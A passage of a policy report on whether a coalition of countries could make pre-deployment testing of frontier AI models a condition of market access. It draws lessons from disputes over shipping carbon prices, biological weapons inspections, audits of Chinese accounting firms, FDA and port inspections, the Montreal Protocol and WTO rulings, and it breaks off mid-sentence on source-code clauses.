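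The opponents had also found a legal argument that would remove the majority's advantage. Several delegations said the pollution treaty's annex on air pollution does not permit mandatory payments, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026). If they are right, supporters might need a new treaty, which would bind only the countries that joined it.

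In London, delegates settled for an outline of a weaker plan. According to Carbon Brief, the outline replaces two sets of emissions limits with one that would split into two later, but it doesn't specify when or at what level. It also includes a proposal from a group of countries, including Saudi Arabia and Iraq, to let a shipping company that missed its target invest in clean shipping projects instead of paying into the fund, which means the company might profit from missing the target.

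Negotiators will work on the new text in April 2027, and another important meeting will follow in October, according to Marine Link's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price* (2026). Ships would have to comply from 2030 at the earliest, two years later than originally planned. Tuvalu, a Pacific island state threatened by rising seas, may take the matter to the International Court of Justice, its minister Simon Kofe said in WSOC-TV's *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026).

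### Inspectors for biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans developing and possessing biological weapons but provides no inspectors to check compliance. This weakness became clear in the early 1990s, when Russia admitted that the Soviet Union had run a large secret weapons programme while a member. From 1995 to 2001, members negotiated an inspection protocol.

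Under the draft, each country would have declared its most relevant laboratories and factories, including private ones. Inspectors from a new international organisation would have visited some of these sites at random and could also have investigated a site after an accusation. To protect trade secrets, a company could have covered equipment, removed documents and limited where the inspectors went.

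Like any treaty of this kind, the protocol would have applied to an American drug company only if the United States joined and passed a law letting the inspectors in. The negotiators also worked by consensus, so any one government could block the text's adoption.

The United States rejected the draft inspection protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention on 25 July 2001. Its ambassador, Donald Mahley, told the negotiating group that the draft "would put national security and confidential business information at risk". The United States had the world's largest biotechnology industry and an extensive biological defence programme, so it expected to reveal more than most countries. American drug companies had opposed routine visits for years because they feared that an inspector could learn a valuable production method from a short look at the equipment.

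Mahley also argued that the inspections would not work. A fermenter that produces vaccine can also produce anthrax, and a small weapons programme is easy to hide or clean up before a visit. The protocol's supporters replied that inspectors could be useful without finding a weapon, by comparing a site with its declaration, asking about discrepancies and making cheating harder. Mahley was probably right that the inspections would have missed some violations, but that does not mean they would have been useless, and nobody has tested either claim.

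The consensus rule already gave the American government a veto, so it did not need to threaten anyone. In December 2001, on the last day of a review conference, it proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate. The other members were furious, and the conference adjourned for a year. When they met again, they agreed only to hold annual discussions on subjects such as laboratory security and disease surveillance.

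The other countries decided that the protocol was not worth having without the United States, though they could have adopted it among themselves, as supporters of a landmine ban had done in 1997 without the United States, Russia or China. Several had their own objections and may have been content to let the Americans take the blame. A quarter-century later the convention still has no inspectors, although Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce it with AI's help.

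Of the four disputes, this one has the subject closest to pre-deployment testing. In both, outsiders would examine private companies' most valuable secrets for a danger they might miss, and the company's government might have defence work in the same building. An AI developer could hardly hide part of a model the way a drug company could cover a fermenter, so its fears about secrets might be harder to settle.

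### Did law or power decide?

| Dispute | How the rule would reach foreign companies | Main pressure against it | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline carbon charge | Use of an EU airport | Threatened ban on compliance, withheld aircraft orders | The charge on flights within Europe and a weaker global scheme |
| Global minimum tax | Taxes on local subsidiaries | Higher American taxes on foreign investors | Minimum taxes on profits earned locally |
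| Carbon price for ships | Inspection in port | Threatened port fees, visa limits and sanctions | An outline for further talks |
| Biological weapons inspections | The home state's own law | A veto under the consensus rule | Meetings without inspections |

Power, rather than legal rulings, decided the airline and tax disputes. The EU retreated even though it had won its court case, and the G7 gave way on the tax while the legal challenge was still pending. In both cases the supporters abandoned their position because keeping it had become too damaging. The International Criminal Court has faced similar pressure from American sanctions but still claims jurisdiction over non-members' nationals. This may be partly because the court's members would have to amend its founding treaty to give way, whereas the European Commission only had to propose a delay.

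Legal procedure mattered more in the other two disputes, though it was not the only factor. The consensus rule let the United States stop the biological weapons protocol without offering or threatening anything. At the IMO, opponents could not rely on a veto, and their 16 votes in April were far too few to stop the framework. They needed other governments to change their votes, and threats helped them achieve this. Their task was easier because a simple majority could adjourn the meeting. A coalition that adopts standards by majority vote would avoid the veto, but a home state could still pressure members one at a time.

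Law also influenced which parts of these rules survived. The EU kept its charge on foreign airlines' flights between European cities, and Ireland kept its tax on American companies' Irish profits. A home state finds it awkward to attack such rules because it also charges and taxes foreign companies on its own territory. The EU and the tax group gave up the parts that depended on emissions over the ocean or profits earned in America. A testing rule tied to sales in Norway would be similarly awkward for a home state to attack.

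Much of the pressure fell on people and companies that the rule did not concern, such as Airbus, which did not write the carbon charge, and Filipino sailors who needed American visas and had no vote at the IMO. A testing coalition should therefore expect a home state to target what the members value, which may have nothing to do with AI. The United States has already threatened trade measures over other countries' digital rules.

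These disputes all became famous because the home state resisted, so they do not show how often home states succeed. Governments accept many foreign rules without much argument. Airlines and shipping companies faced large annual payments, whereas a test lasting a few weeks might cost a frontier developer little unless it delayed a launch. However, testing could reveal a developer's secrets, and a government is more likely to regard it as a threat to national security than a fuel bill.

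### Were the partial results worth having?

The airline charge produced a modest benefit. Flights within Europe account for only about a quarter of the emissions that the EU originally meant to cover, and the worldwide scheme's requirements for airlines are much weaker. Still, the wider coverage that European governments gave up would have been hard to keep, and they got a global scheme that ICAO had failed to produce on its own. The surviving part of the minimum tax is probably worth more, since countries can keep taxing American subsidiaries that they might otherwise have competed to attract with lower rates.

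It is too early to judge the shipping outline. Most countries supported the central features of the original framework, according to the World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026), and two years of concessions have not yet won over their opponents. If the 2027 talks fail too, supporters will have weakened their plan and got nothing in return. The biological weapons negotiators got almost nothing from six years of work on the protocol. By refusing to go on without the United States, they also gave up the chance to find out whether inspections worked anywhere.

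When only some countries take part, a rule on AI testing could be less useful than a tax. Ireland benefits from the tax it collects even if other countries collect none, but a test required in Norway would not protect Norwegians from an untested model that its developer released only elsewhere. If the developer sold the same model everywhere, however, other countries would also learn about it from Norway's test, as long as the results were shared.

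The tax settlement also suggests what a home state might offer. The American government could ask the coalition to exempt American developers because American institutes already test their models. This would give market states some protection if the tests were compulsory and thorough, and if those states could see the results. If the tests remained voluntary, the coalition would be giving up its own requirement in exchange for tests that developers could refuse.

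## Which regimes reached companies in states that had not agreed?

Home states cannot always shield their companies from other governments' demands. American inspectors now check the work of Chinese accounting firms that Beijing had closed to them for more than a decade, and they visit medicine and food factories around the world. European port officials detain ships from countries that never joined the treaties the officials are enforcing. Every country has joined the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, whose members had agreed to restrict trade with outsiders. In each case, the governments making the demand controlled access to something foreign companies wanted, such as a stock exchange or a harbour, and none of them sent inspectors into another country without its permission.

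### Chinese auditors and American stock exchanges

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after the accounting fraud at Enron. The board inspects the firms that audit companies listed on American exchanges, including foreign audit firms. If a Chinese accounting firm audits a company whose shares trade in New York, the board's inspectors want to see the audit papers, which record what the auditors checked and found.

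China kept foreign audit inspectors out, treating audit papers as possible state secrets and inspections as an intrusion on its sovereignty. Since March 2020 its securities law has also forbidden foreign regulators to collect evidence in the country directly. According to PCAOB (2021), Chinese officials said they could give access only under a cooperative agreement, but repeatedly took positions that kept one from being completed or fully carried out. The dispute became more urgent in April 2020, when Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York, disclosed that staff had apparently invented sales worth about $300 million.

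The U.S. Congress' *Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act* (2020) requires the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, to identify listed companies whose auditors the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) cannot fully inspect because of a foreign authority's position. After three such years in a row, the SEC must ban trading in the company's shares on exchanges and elsewhere in the American market. A company can end a first ban by hiring an auditor that the PCAOB has inspected. If it then has one more year without inspections, the second ban lasts at least five years. The Act does not order the Chinese government or Chinese auditors to do anything.

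This put the burden on companies such as Alibaba, which could not make Beijing open their auditors' files. But it also gave some of China's most valuable companies a reason to want their government to change its position. In December 2021 the PCAOB formally found that China was obstructing it. In roughly the previous 13 months, 15 accounting firms in mainland China and Hong Kong had signed audit reports for 191 companies with a combined value of about $1.9 trillion. The first trading bans were due in 2024.

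China began to give way well before then. In April 2022 its securities regulator proposed dropping a rule that Chinese authorities should carry out most on-site inspections themselves and foreign regulators should rely on the results, according to Davis Polk's *U.S. and Chinese regulators made progress on PCAOB oversight* (2022). On 26 August the two sides signed an agreement. As the PCAOB described it, the inspectors could:

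- choose which firms, audits and possible violations to examine, without consulting Chinese authorities;
- see complete audit papers and keep the information they needed;
- interview and take testimony from anyone involved in those audits.

A testing coalition could adapt these terms to AI. Its institute would choose which models to examine, see the developer's full test results and question the engineers who ran the tests.

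The two governments have not published the agreement, and their descriptions of it differ in emphasis. The SEC said that nobody could withhold or black out anything in the audit papers and that American investigators could question witnesses directly. China's regulator said its officials would "take part in and assist in" the interviews. The Americans receive documents through that regulator, and their inspectors may view but not copy some restricted data, such as personal information.

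The law firm Davis Polk also noted that Chinese law makes the listed company mainly responsible for protecting sensitive information. It expected companies to help decide whether the material they had given their auditors contained state secrets. Even an inspector who reads an auditor's entire file cannot see what the company left out of it. A test of an AI model would have the same weakness if it relied on documents the developer had written with inspectors in mind.

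### Testing the agreement

The PCAOB tested whether China would keep its word. From September to November 2022, it sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks. They inspected two firms, KPMG Huazhen and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong, and reviewed eight audits. The staff deliberately chose kinds of audits that China had previously refused to open, including audits of large state-owned enterprises, according to PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022). They also asked for documents in two batches to see whether China would meet both deadlines, which it did.

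The US inspection team was more than twice the usual size and stayed about three weeks longer, according to Quartz's *The US accounting watchdog’s milestone ends uncertainty*. The financial journalist Enoch Yiu reported that Beijing had never before let audit records leave the mainland for inspection. On 15 December the board withdrew its finding of obstruction. The sample of eight audits was small, but it covered the most sensitive cases, which makes it better evidence of access than a larger sample that China had helped to choose.

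In inspection reports published in May 2023, the PCAOB concluded that the auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinions in seven of the eight audits. This did not mean the companies' accounts were false, and the board had said that first inspections in other countries produced similar findings. In November 2023 the board, which had had no access to Chinese firms less than two years earlier, fined three of them and four individuals a total of $7.9 million, according to its *All International Updates*.

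The PCAOB credits the 2020 law for this access. The timing supports that claim, since more than a decade of negotiation had produced no reliable access, though the board has an interest in praising a law that increased its power. Falling market values may have added to the pressure. Quartz put the value of Chinese companies listed in the United States at $775 billion in September 2022, down from $1.3 trillion in June. No company is known to have lost its listing under the law.

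In August 2022, two weeks before the agreement and before inspectors arrived, five state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life Insurance, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. They blamed low trading volumes, high costs and regulatory issues, according to South China Morning Post's *China Life Insurance, PetroChina and Sinopec to delist from NYSE*. Four of them kept their listings in Hong Kong and mainland China, Deccan Herald reported, so they gave up relatively little. Delisting was a much more serious threat to a private technology company that relied on American investors.

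### Has the access lasted?

A second round of inspections began in 2023 and covered about a dozen companies, including Tencent Music and the ride-hailing company Didi, according to unnamed sources quoted by Taipei Times (2023). When the PCAOB debated its 2026 budget, a board member said inspectors had covered every mainland and Hong Kong firm auditing American-listed companies. At the end of 2025 the board had no finding of obstruction in force against any country, according to PCAOB's *Board Determinations Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act*.

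American officials still use the threat of a trading ban. In December 2022, just after China had complied, Congress cut the time before a ban from three years to two. In February 2025 Trump told officials to check whether companies covered by the law met adequate auditing standards. Fortune (2025) reported that an index of Chinese companies listed in the United States fell 5.2 percent on the next trading day, although Trump's order also dealt with other limits on investment.

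A year later, SEC chair Paul Atkins told senators that new PCAOB members would look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement, according to *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance* (Roland, 2026). He called oversight of Chinese auditors "one of the main issues" for the board, according to *Chinese Auditor Oversight Set for Renewed Scrutiny Under Atkins* (Bloomberg Tax, 2026). Neither report gives evidence that China had broken the agreement.

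In October 2026 the board's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in China. He watched inspectors at work in Shanghai and met the head of the securities regulator and a vice minister of finance in Beijing, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026). The first inspections had taken place in Hong Kong, so the work in Shanghai suggests China has become more comfortable with them. The American side repeated that it would not lower its inspection standards for China, according to Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026).

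American leverage may nevertheless be shrinking. Initial public offerings in Hong Kong raised HK$404 billion (about US$52 billion) in the first ten months of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Beijing is also tightening control over where companies may list. In November its regulator told law firms that it would not let some newer companies registered abroad list outside the mainland unless they first moved their registration to China, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing to bar young ‘red-chip’ firms from listing outside mainland China*. If fewer Chinese companies need to list in New York, Beijing has less reason to admit the inspectors.

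### Foreign factories that supply the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) carries out about 3,000 foreign inspections a year in more than 90 countries, according to figures it gave in 2025. It cannot force a factory in Japan or India to admit its inspectors, so Congress passed a food safety law in 2011 that requires the United States to turn away food from a foreign factory if the owner or the foreign government refuses to let American inspectors in. A factory that does not admit them within 24 hours of a request, or by another agreed time, counts as having refused.

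A 2012 US law treats a drug as adulterated if the owner or operator of the factory that made it delays, limits or refuses an inspection, and the FDA can stop adulterated drugs at the border. It does this by adding the factory to an import alert, a list that lets officials hold the factory's shipments without examining them. In 2016, for example, the FDA reported that employees of Nippon Fine Chemical, a Japanese maker of drug ingredients, had stood shoulder to shoulder to keep an inspector out of part of a plant. The agency put the plant on an import alert.

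The obstruction was enough for the FDA to act, without proof that anything was wrong with the ingredients. A coalition could use the same rule for AI. Without a test, a regulator would struggle to show that a new model can help someone make a pathogen, so a rule that required such proof would reward developers for refusing to be tested. If refusing keeps the model off the market, the developer has to decide whether the sales are worth a test.

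Approval of new medicines is even closer to pre-deployment testing, because the company cannot sell the drug until it is approved. The FDA often inspects the factory before deciding whether to approve a drug. During the Covid-19 pandemic, when its inspectors could not travel, the agency delayed decisions on some medicines even though the manufacturers had not obstructed inspections.

Foreign governments can also obstruct inspections. China was slow to give visas to additional FDA inspectors until Vice President Joe Biden raised the matter in Beijing in December 2013. The 2012 rule on medicines covers obstruction only by people in charge of the factory, whereas the 2011 rule on food also covers obstruction by the foreign government. A testing coalition would do better to copy the food rule, since the US government might forbid OpenAI to hand over a model even if the company were willing.

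Closing the market can also hurt the country that closes it. In late 2022 FDA inspectors found serious failures, including shredded records, at an Indian factory of Intas Pharmaceuticals. Intas stopped production there, and the United States ran short of cisplatin, a common cancer drug. The FDA then allowed temporary imports of an unapproved Chinese version. It has also exempted some medicines from import alerts to prevent shortages. A hospital whose systems depend on one company's AI model might ask a coalition for a similar exemption.

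### Ships that visit a foreign port

A ship is mainly subject to the laws of its flag state, the country where the owner registered it. Some flag states do little to enforce safety rules, so countries also inspect foreign ships that enter their ports. The planned carbon price for ships would have relied on this practice, called port state control.

The main treaties on ship safety and pollution require their members to give ships from non-parties "no more favourable treatment" than other ships. If a country has not joined a treaty on preventing oil spills, its ships have no certificate under that treaty, but when one of them enters Rotterdam, Dutch inspectors can check whether it meets an equivalent standard. That country has no new duty, because the Netherlands is only setting conditions for the use of its own port.

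An inspector normally starts by checking the ship's certificates and walking around the vessel. If something suggests a serious problem, such as a broken lifeboat or a crew that cannot carry out a fire drill, the inspector examines the ship more closely. A clearly unsafe ship must stay in port until the owner repairs it or arranges to have it repaired elsewhere. The owner pays the costs and also loses business each day the ship is in port.

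European countries and Canada coordinate these inspections through the Paris Memorandum of Understanding. They have recently carried out roughly 17,000 inspections a year, and about 4 percent (around 700) have led to a detention. They share the results, so a ship that passes in Hamburg may not need another full inspection in Marseille. A ship with repeated detentions can lose access to every port in the region. The members also rank flag states by their record and inspect ships from the worst performers more often, which gives a flag state some reason to improve.

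A treaty on seafarers' working conditions affected American ships even though the United States had not joined it. When the treaty took effect in 2013, these ships risked delays in foreign ports because they could not show the usual certificate. The US Coast Guard therefore set up a voluntary programme to inspect them against the treaty's standards and give them a document to show foreign officials.

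Port inspections work only if the ship comes to port. Many old tankers that carry sanctioned Russian oil avoid European ports and trade with countries with looser checks. They can still spill oil off Denmark or Estonia as they pass. An untested AI model that its developer offers only outside the coalition would create a similar problem.

### Trade limits in the Montreal Protocol

In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, chiefly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. They worried that factories might move to countries outside the treaty and sell their chemicals back to its members. From the beginning of 1990, Article 4 therefore required members to ban CFC imports from non-members, and a later ban covered exports to them. Members also agreed to stop importing certain products containing CFCs from non-members,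 such as refrigerators and car air conditioners.

A country outside the treaty would thus lose both customers and suppliers, and its losses would grow as more countries joined. But the article let the members exempt a non-party from the trade restrictions if it showed that it met the same limits and reported the same data. A testing coalition could require similar proof before granting the exemption that the American government might seek, if trade law allows such conditions.

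The trade ban's importance is hard to measure because almost every large economy joined before the ban could hurt it much. The researcher Duncan Brack concluded in *International Trade and the Montreal Protocol* (1996) that the ban had helped persuade countries to join, citing South Korea, which depended heavily on exports and joined in 1992. The economist Scott Barrett went further in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), treating the trade restrictions as central to the treaty's success. He thought the threat was credible because members would want to stop production from moving to non-members anyway.

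China and India are weaker examples. Both refused to join at first, arguing that rich countries had caused most of the damage to the ozone layer. In 1990 members agreed to create a fund of $160 million to help developing countries switch to other chemicals, with another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The trade ban may have influenced them too, but the fund addressed their stated objection. Falling costs of alternative chemicals and strong evidence of an ozone hole over Antarctica also made membership easier to accept everywhere.

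The Montreal Protocol differs most from an AI testing treaty in who joined first. The United States and European countries, which produced most of the world's CFCs, helped write it. DuPont, the largest producer, came to support international limits and was developing alternatives to sell. The trade ban targeted countries with smaller industries that might take the leading producers' place. Under an AI testing treaty without the United States and China, countries that mostly buy frontier models would have to put pressure on the countries that build them.

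### What made these regimes work?

The four regimes used similar pressure under quite different conditions:

| Condition | Chinese audits | Foreign factories | Ships | Ozone treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of access | American investors' money | The largest market for medicines | Ports across a whole region | Trade with most of the world |
| Spotting a breach | Easy if China refuses access | Easy if a factory refuses entry | Fairly easy once the ship is in port | Easy for chemicals, hard for some products |
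| Alternatives for the company | Hong Kong and mainland exchanges | Other countries' buyers | Ports elsewhere | Its home market and a few others |
| Secrecy | Possible state secrets | Production methods | Little | Little, as members checked goods rather than factories |
| Home state's interest in agreeing | Foreign capital for its companies | Exports | Business for its ships | Trade, aid and protection from radiation |

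A coalition could offer a large market, but only with the right members. The United States could threaten Chinese companies and foreign drug makers on its own because so much money was at stake, while European countries combined their ports. A coalition that included the EU would also control a market AI developers want, but Norway, Kenya and Singapore on their own would not. OpenAI and Anthropic would still have their home market if they were shut out, just as Chinese companies would have if they had lost their New York listings. China still gave way, which suggests that a threat can work even when companies could survive the loss.

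Refusals would be easy to spot. If OpenAI launched a model in Norway without a test, the launch would be as visible as a ship in port. It would be harder to check whether the model on sale is the one that passed, because developers often update models without changing what users see. A model used only internally, such as in a data centre in Texas, would be harder still to detect, like a tanker that never comes to port.

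The Montreal Protocol also had trouble with products that were made using CFCs but did not contain them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFCs. Under Article 4, members were to consider banning these products from non-parties as well. In 1993 they decided that this was not feasible, because inspectors could not reliably tell how a manufacturer had cleaned a board. A coalition would have the same difficulty if a Norwegian company bought engineering designs that an American firm had produced with an untested model. It would probably have to limit its rule to the models themselves and exclude most goods and services made with them.

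A coalition's leverage could depend on whether customers have alternatives. If Anthropic accepted a test and OpenAI refused, OpenAI could lose customers in member states to Anthropic. If every frontier developer refused, the coalition would have to go without the best models or make exceptions, as governments do for medicines when patients would otherwise suffer. The FDA did this with cisplatin. Getting at least one leading developer to accept early should therefore be a high priority for the coalition.

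Secrecy is a more serious obstacle for AI than it was for any of the four regimes. An audit file can embarrass a company or reveal a state secret, but someone who copied a frontier model's parameters would have the product itself. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* found a trade-off between transparency and secrecy in older security treaties, and Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) expect governments to allow more access to AI systems if they think the risks are greater. If so, a serious accident could do more than any legal argument to persuade governments to allow access to laboratories.

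The audit agreement suggests a way to reduce the problem. PCAOB inspectors checked the work of Alibaba's auditor rather than auditing Alibaba themselves. A coalition could similarly let an independent American evaluator test a model on the developer's own computers, so the parameters would never leave the company, and then inspect the evaluator's records and question its staff. The records could be dangerous if they described how to get a model to help with a weapon, so the coalition might have to accept view-only access to some of them. It would also need evaluators who do not depend on the developer for most of their income, since such dependence has been a persistent problem in accounting.

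Timing would be harder to fix. American inspectors first gained full access to Chinese audits 20 years after Congress created the PCAOB, and almost two years after lawmakers threatened to delist the companies. The delay was acceptable because companies file accounts every year and inspectors can return to old ones. A frontier developer may release several models in two years. A coalition could not wait that long for each test, so it would have to negotiate lasting access to a developer and keep a much shorter deadline for refusals.

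AI is furthest from meeting the condition that the home state wants to agree. China wanted its companies to raise money abroad, and flag states want their ships to keep trading. The American government wants its AI developers to sell abroad, but it rejects global control of AI and could see foreign testing as a threat to its lead or its defences. A coalition might have more success if it did not ask the United States to join a treaty. CAISI, the American AI safety institute, could test models against the coalition's standards and issue certificates, as the Coast Guard did for ships, while Washington continued to reject the treaty.

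## Does trade law allow testing as a condition of market access?

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules would probably let a coalition require a test before a frontier model goes on sale, as long as the coalition treated foreign developers fairly and accepted equivalent tests from elsewhere. A rule that accepted only tests by the coalition's own laboratories would be much easier to challenge. The United States, China and the countries that signed the Call for Control all belong to the WTO, so either home state could bring a complaint against a coalition member. OpenAI could not, because only governments can bring WTO cases. No government had yet brought one over an AI rule, according to the WTO's *Trading with Intelligence* (2025), so the best guides are two older disputes, about shrimp and online betting.

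### Is a model a good or a service?

The WTO's main agreement on services is the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), and its main agreement on goods is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). When a firm in Oslo pays to use a model that runs on servers in Texas, it is most naturally seen as buying a service. A car or a robot that contains a model is a good. A model that someone downloads and runs locally is harder to classify. Since 1998, WTO members have discussed how to treat software delivered over the internet, but they have not agreed.

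*Trading with Intelligence* describes the development and use of AI as essentially a computer service, but doesn't claim to settle its legal classification. *Generative AI in Cross-Border Trade* treats the choice of classification as strategic, because it determines which duties a government has.

The duties on goods apply to almost everything a country imports, while those on services depend largely on what each country has promised. Every WTO member must treat service suppliers from all other members alike, with few exceptions. But it has to open its market to foreign suppliers, and treat them no worse than its own, only in the sectors it has listed. Of 141 national lists (the EU counts as one), 84 include some computer services and 53 include the whole sector, according to the WTO. A country that had listed no computer services could test foreign developers and exempt its own, but it could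 not test American developers and exempt Canadian ones.

Governments made many of these promises in the 1990s, and *Data-Driven Platform as Service* asks whether commitments from before Google existed still make sense for digital platforms. Some governments might now say they never meant to include AI, but that legal defence has a poor record. China argued that its promise on distributing sound recordings covered only physical products such as CDs, but the WTO's judges ruled in 2009 that it also covered music sold online.

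### Duties and exceptions

If Norway required a test for models sold as a service, GATS would require it to run the scheme reasonably, objectively and impartially in the sectors where it has made commitments. GATS also forbids certain limits on market access, such as a cap on the number of suppliers. A test that any competent developer can pass is a quality requirement and probably not a cap.

For goods, the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade adds more detailed duties. A technical rule must not discriminate, and it must not restrict trade more than necessary for a legitimate aim, such as safety. Governments must normally notify other members of a draft and consider their comments. They must also accept test results from other countries whenever possible, if they are satisfied that those tests give equivalent assurance. It is uncertain how well this agreement suits a product that keeps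 changing after its sale, a problem that *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law* examines.

A government that breaches one of the main duties in GATS or GATT can still rely on an exception. Both agreements allow measures necessary to protect public morals or human life and health. GATS also allows measures to protect public order, but only against a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society. Preventing attacks on hospitals or the spread of an engineered disease should qualify.

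It may be harder to prove that the threat is real, but a 2001 ruling helps. The WTO's judges upheld a French ban on asbestos and held that each country may choose its own level of protection. They also accepted that a government may rely on respected scientists who hold a minority view, so Norway would not have to wait until every expert agreed about AI. It would still have to show that testing contributes to safety, and the known weaknesses of tests would weaken its case.

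The national security exception is less suitable than its name suggests because it mostly covers military supplies, nuclear materials and measures taken in wartime or another emergency in international relations. A WTO panel (the judges who first hear a case) ruled in 2019 that it could review whether such an emergency existed, but the US government maintains that each country decides this for itself. China challenged US controls on chip exports to China in December 2022, and the United States has defended them on national security grounds (Jaffe 2026). The US government would therefore find it awkward to deny Norway the same freedom, although a panel could disagree with both countries.

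### Shrimp and turtles

Shrimp nets drown sea turtles unless fitted with a trapdoor that lets the turtles escape. The United States required its own fishing boats to use these trapdoors, and in 1989 Congress banned shrimp imports from countries that did not protect turtles adequately. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the WTO that the United States was using its market to dictate how foreigners fished in other waters.

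The first panel agreed with them, reasoning that a country could not make access to its market depend on another government's policies. In 1998 the Appellate Body, which then heard appeals from panels, rejected that reasoning. It found that many exceptions in the goods agreement would be useless if such conditions were automatically illegal. It also noted that the turtles migrated through American waters, which gave the United States a connection with them.

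The United States still lost, because of how it had applied the ban:

- It demanded essentially the same programme as its own and did not consider whether another method protected turtles equally well. It even refused shrimp caught with trapdoors if the boat came from a country without American approval.
- It negotiated a turtle treaty with countries in the Americas but made no comparable effort with the four Asian countries. It also gave Caribbean countries three years to adapt and the Asian countries about four months.
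- Countries that applied for approval had no hearing, no written reasons for a refusal and no appeal.

The American government kept the ban but changed how it worked. It accepted other countries' programmes if they were comparably effective, offered training and opened talks with countries around the Indian Ocean. Malaysia sued again and lost in 2001. The judges held that the United States had to negotiate seriously and in good faith but did not have to reach an agreement before applying its rule, since otherwise any country could have blocked the rule by refusing to sign.

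This is probably the most useful ruling for a testing coalition, because it means that American opposition to a treaty would not make the members' own rules unlawful. The connection with the market is also stronger than it was for turtles, because Norwegians would use the model in Norway. But the ruling does not give governments unlimited control over foreign production. Russia is now challenging the EU's carbon charge on imports, which depends on how foreign factories make their goods. In EEAS's *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026* (2026), the EU describes the charge as "non-discriminatory and even-handed", qualities that the American shrimp ban lacked.

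### Online betting

Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean state with fewer than 100,000 people, licensed online casinos that took bets from Americans, although US federal laws prohibited such bets. In 2003 Antigua complained that this prohibition violated a US commitment to open its market for "other recreational services", which Antigua said included gambling.

The Appellate Body agreed in 2005, treating a complete ban on supplying a service from abroad as a quota of zero even though the American laws set no numerical limit. The United States then relied on the exception for public morals and public order, arguing that remote gambling made fraud, money laundering and betting by children harder to prevent.

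The panel had rejected this defence because the United States had not first discussed alternatives with Antigua. The Appellate Body disagreed, since nobody could know whether talks would have produced a solution. It also explained that the defending government must show why its measure is necessary. If the complaining government then proposes a less restrictive alternative, the defending government must show why the alternative would not work well enough.

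The American laws passed that test but failed a later one. Another federal law appeared to let American companies take remote bets on horse races, and the United States could not show that foreign companies had the same right. Remote betting was presumably about as dangerous whether the bookmaker was in Kentucky or Antigua, so even a small exception for local companies was enough to undermine the defence.

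### Accepting only the coalition's laboratories

Suppose Norway, Kenya and Singapore allow a frontier model on their markets only after one of their own laboratories has tested it. The rule applies to every developer, including their own, so it does not formally discriminate, and the three countries can say that they need to see the evidence themselves.

The United States would have a good reply if CAISI had already put the same model through an equally demanding test. Refusing even to consider that test would resemble refusing shrimp caught with a trapdoor in the net. The United States could also use the betting ruling to propose that the members accept CAISI's results when those results give the same assurance. The members would then have to explain why this alternative was not good enough.

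The members might be able to justify refusing to accept CAISI's tests. Anyone can see whether a net has a trapdoor, but a laboratory needs detailed records to judge a test of dangerous capabilities. If CAISI's tests were voluntary, or if it kept the results secret, they would not give foreigners the same protection. The members would be legally safer if they explained this in a published decision than if their law excluded all foreign tests in advance.

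The testing countries' own exemptions would also weaken their case. If Norway let a local company sell an untested model because the company was small, or because the government wanted a national champion, it would repeat the mistake the United States made over horse racing. An exemption based on a model's capability would be easier to defend, because foreign developers could qualify for it too.

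Some European supporters of testing also want to reduce Europe's dependence on American technology, and a complaining government would quote their speeches as evidence of protectionism. *The Political Economy of WTO Exceptions* (2022) proposes that a protectionist motive should defeat an exception only if it becomes the policy's main purpose. That test would help a coalition, but judges have not adopted it as a general rule, so the members would do better to keep industrial policy out of the testing law.

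A rule based on judging whole countries would be even harder to defend. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed that an international body certify jurisdictions and that states ban imports of goods embodying AI from uncertified ones. This would put useful pressure on governments, but it would also shut out careful developers because of their governments' policies, which was one of the faults in the original shrimp ban. The scheme's designers could reduce that risk by letting such developers qualify by having their own systems tested.

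### Accepting equivalent home-state tests

The coalition's case would be much stronger if it also accepted foreign tests that gave equivalent assurance. GATS expressly allows a country to recognise another's standards or certificates, through an agreement or on its own initiative. A country that does this must give other interested countries a fair chance to show that theirs deserve recognition too.

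The shrimp rulings suggest how to run such a system. The coalition would publish what a test must cover and who may carry it out, give every applicant a hearing and written reasons, and provide an appeal. It would give all developers the same time to prepare. It could still reject a foreign certificate if the test left out biology or gave evaluators only the public version of the model, because "equivalent" refers to the level of protection.

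The coalition would also have to treat the two main home states even-handedly. If it spent a year negotiating recognition with Washington and refused to meet Beijing, China would have much the same complaint as the four Asian shrimp exporters. The coalition could still accept American tests and reject Chinese ones, but only for a reason based on the tests. Inviting both governments to talks before the rule took effect would take little effort and could decide a later case.

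Neither outcome is certain, since the WTO's judges have never considered an AI test and earlier rulings do not strictly bind them. Legal scholars have mostly studied the EU AI Act's bans. Soprana's *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT* (2024) examines whether the bans on manipulative systems and social scoring conflict with WTO rules, and Fang's *欧盟《人工智能法案》在GATS规则下的合法性* also concentrates on the Act's bans. A test should be easier to defend than a ban, because a developer that passes can sell its model.

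### Clauses on source code

Many newer trade agreements forbid governments to demand a program's source code, the instructions that programmers write, as a condition of selling it. Software companies wanted these clauses because they feared that officials would pass their secrets to local competitors. The clauses differ in how much room they leave for regulators:

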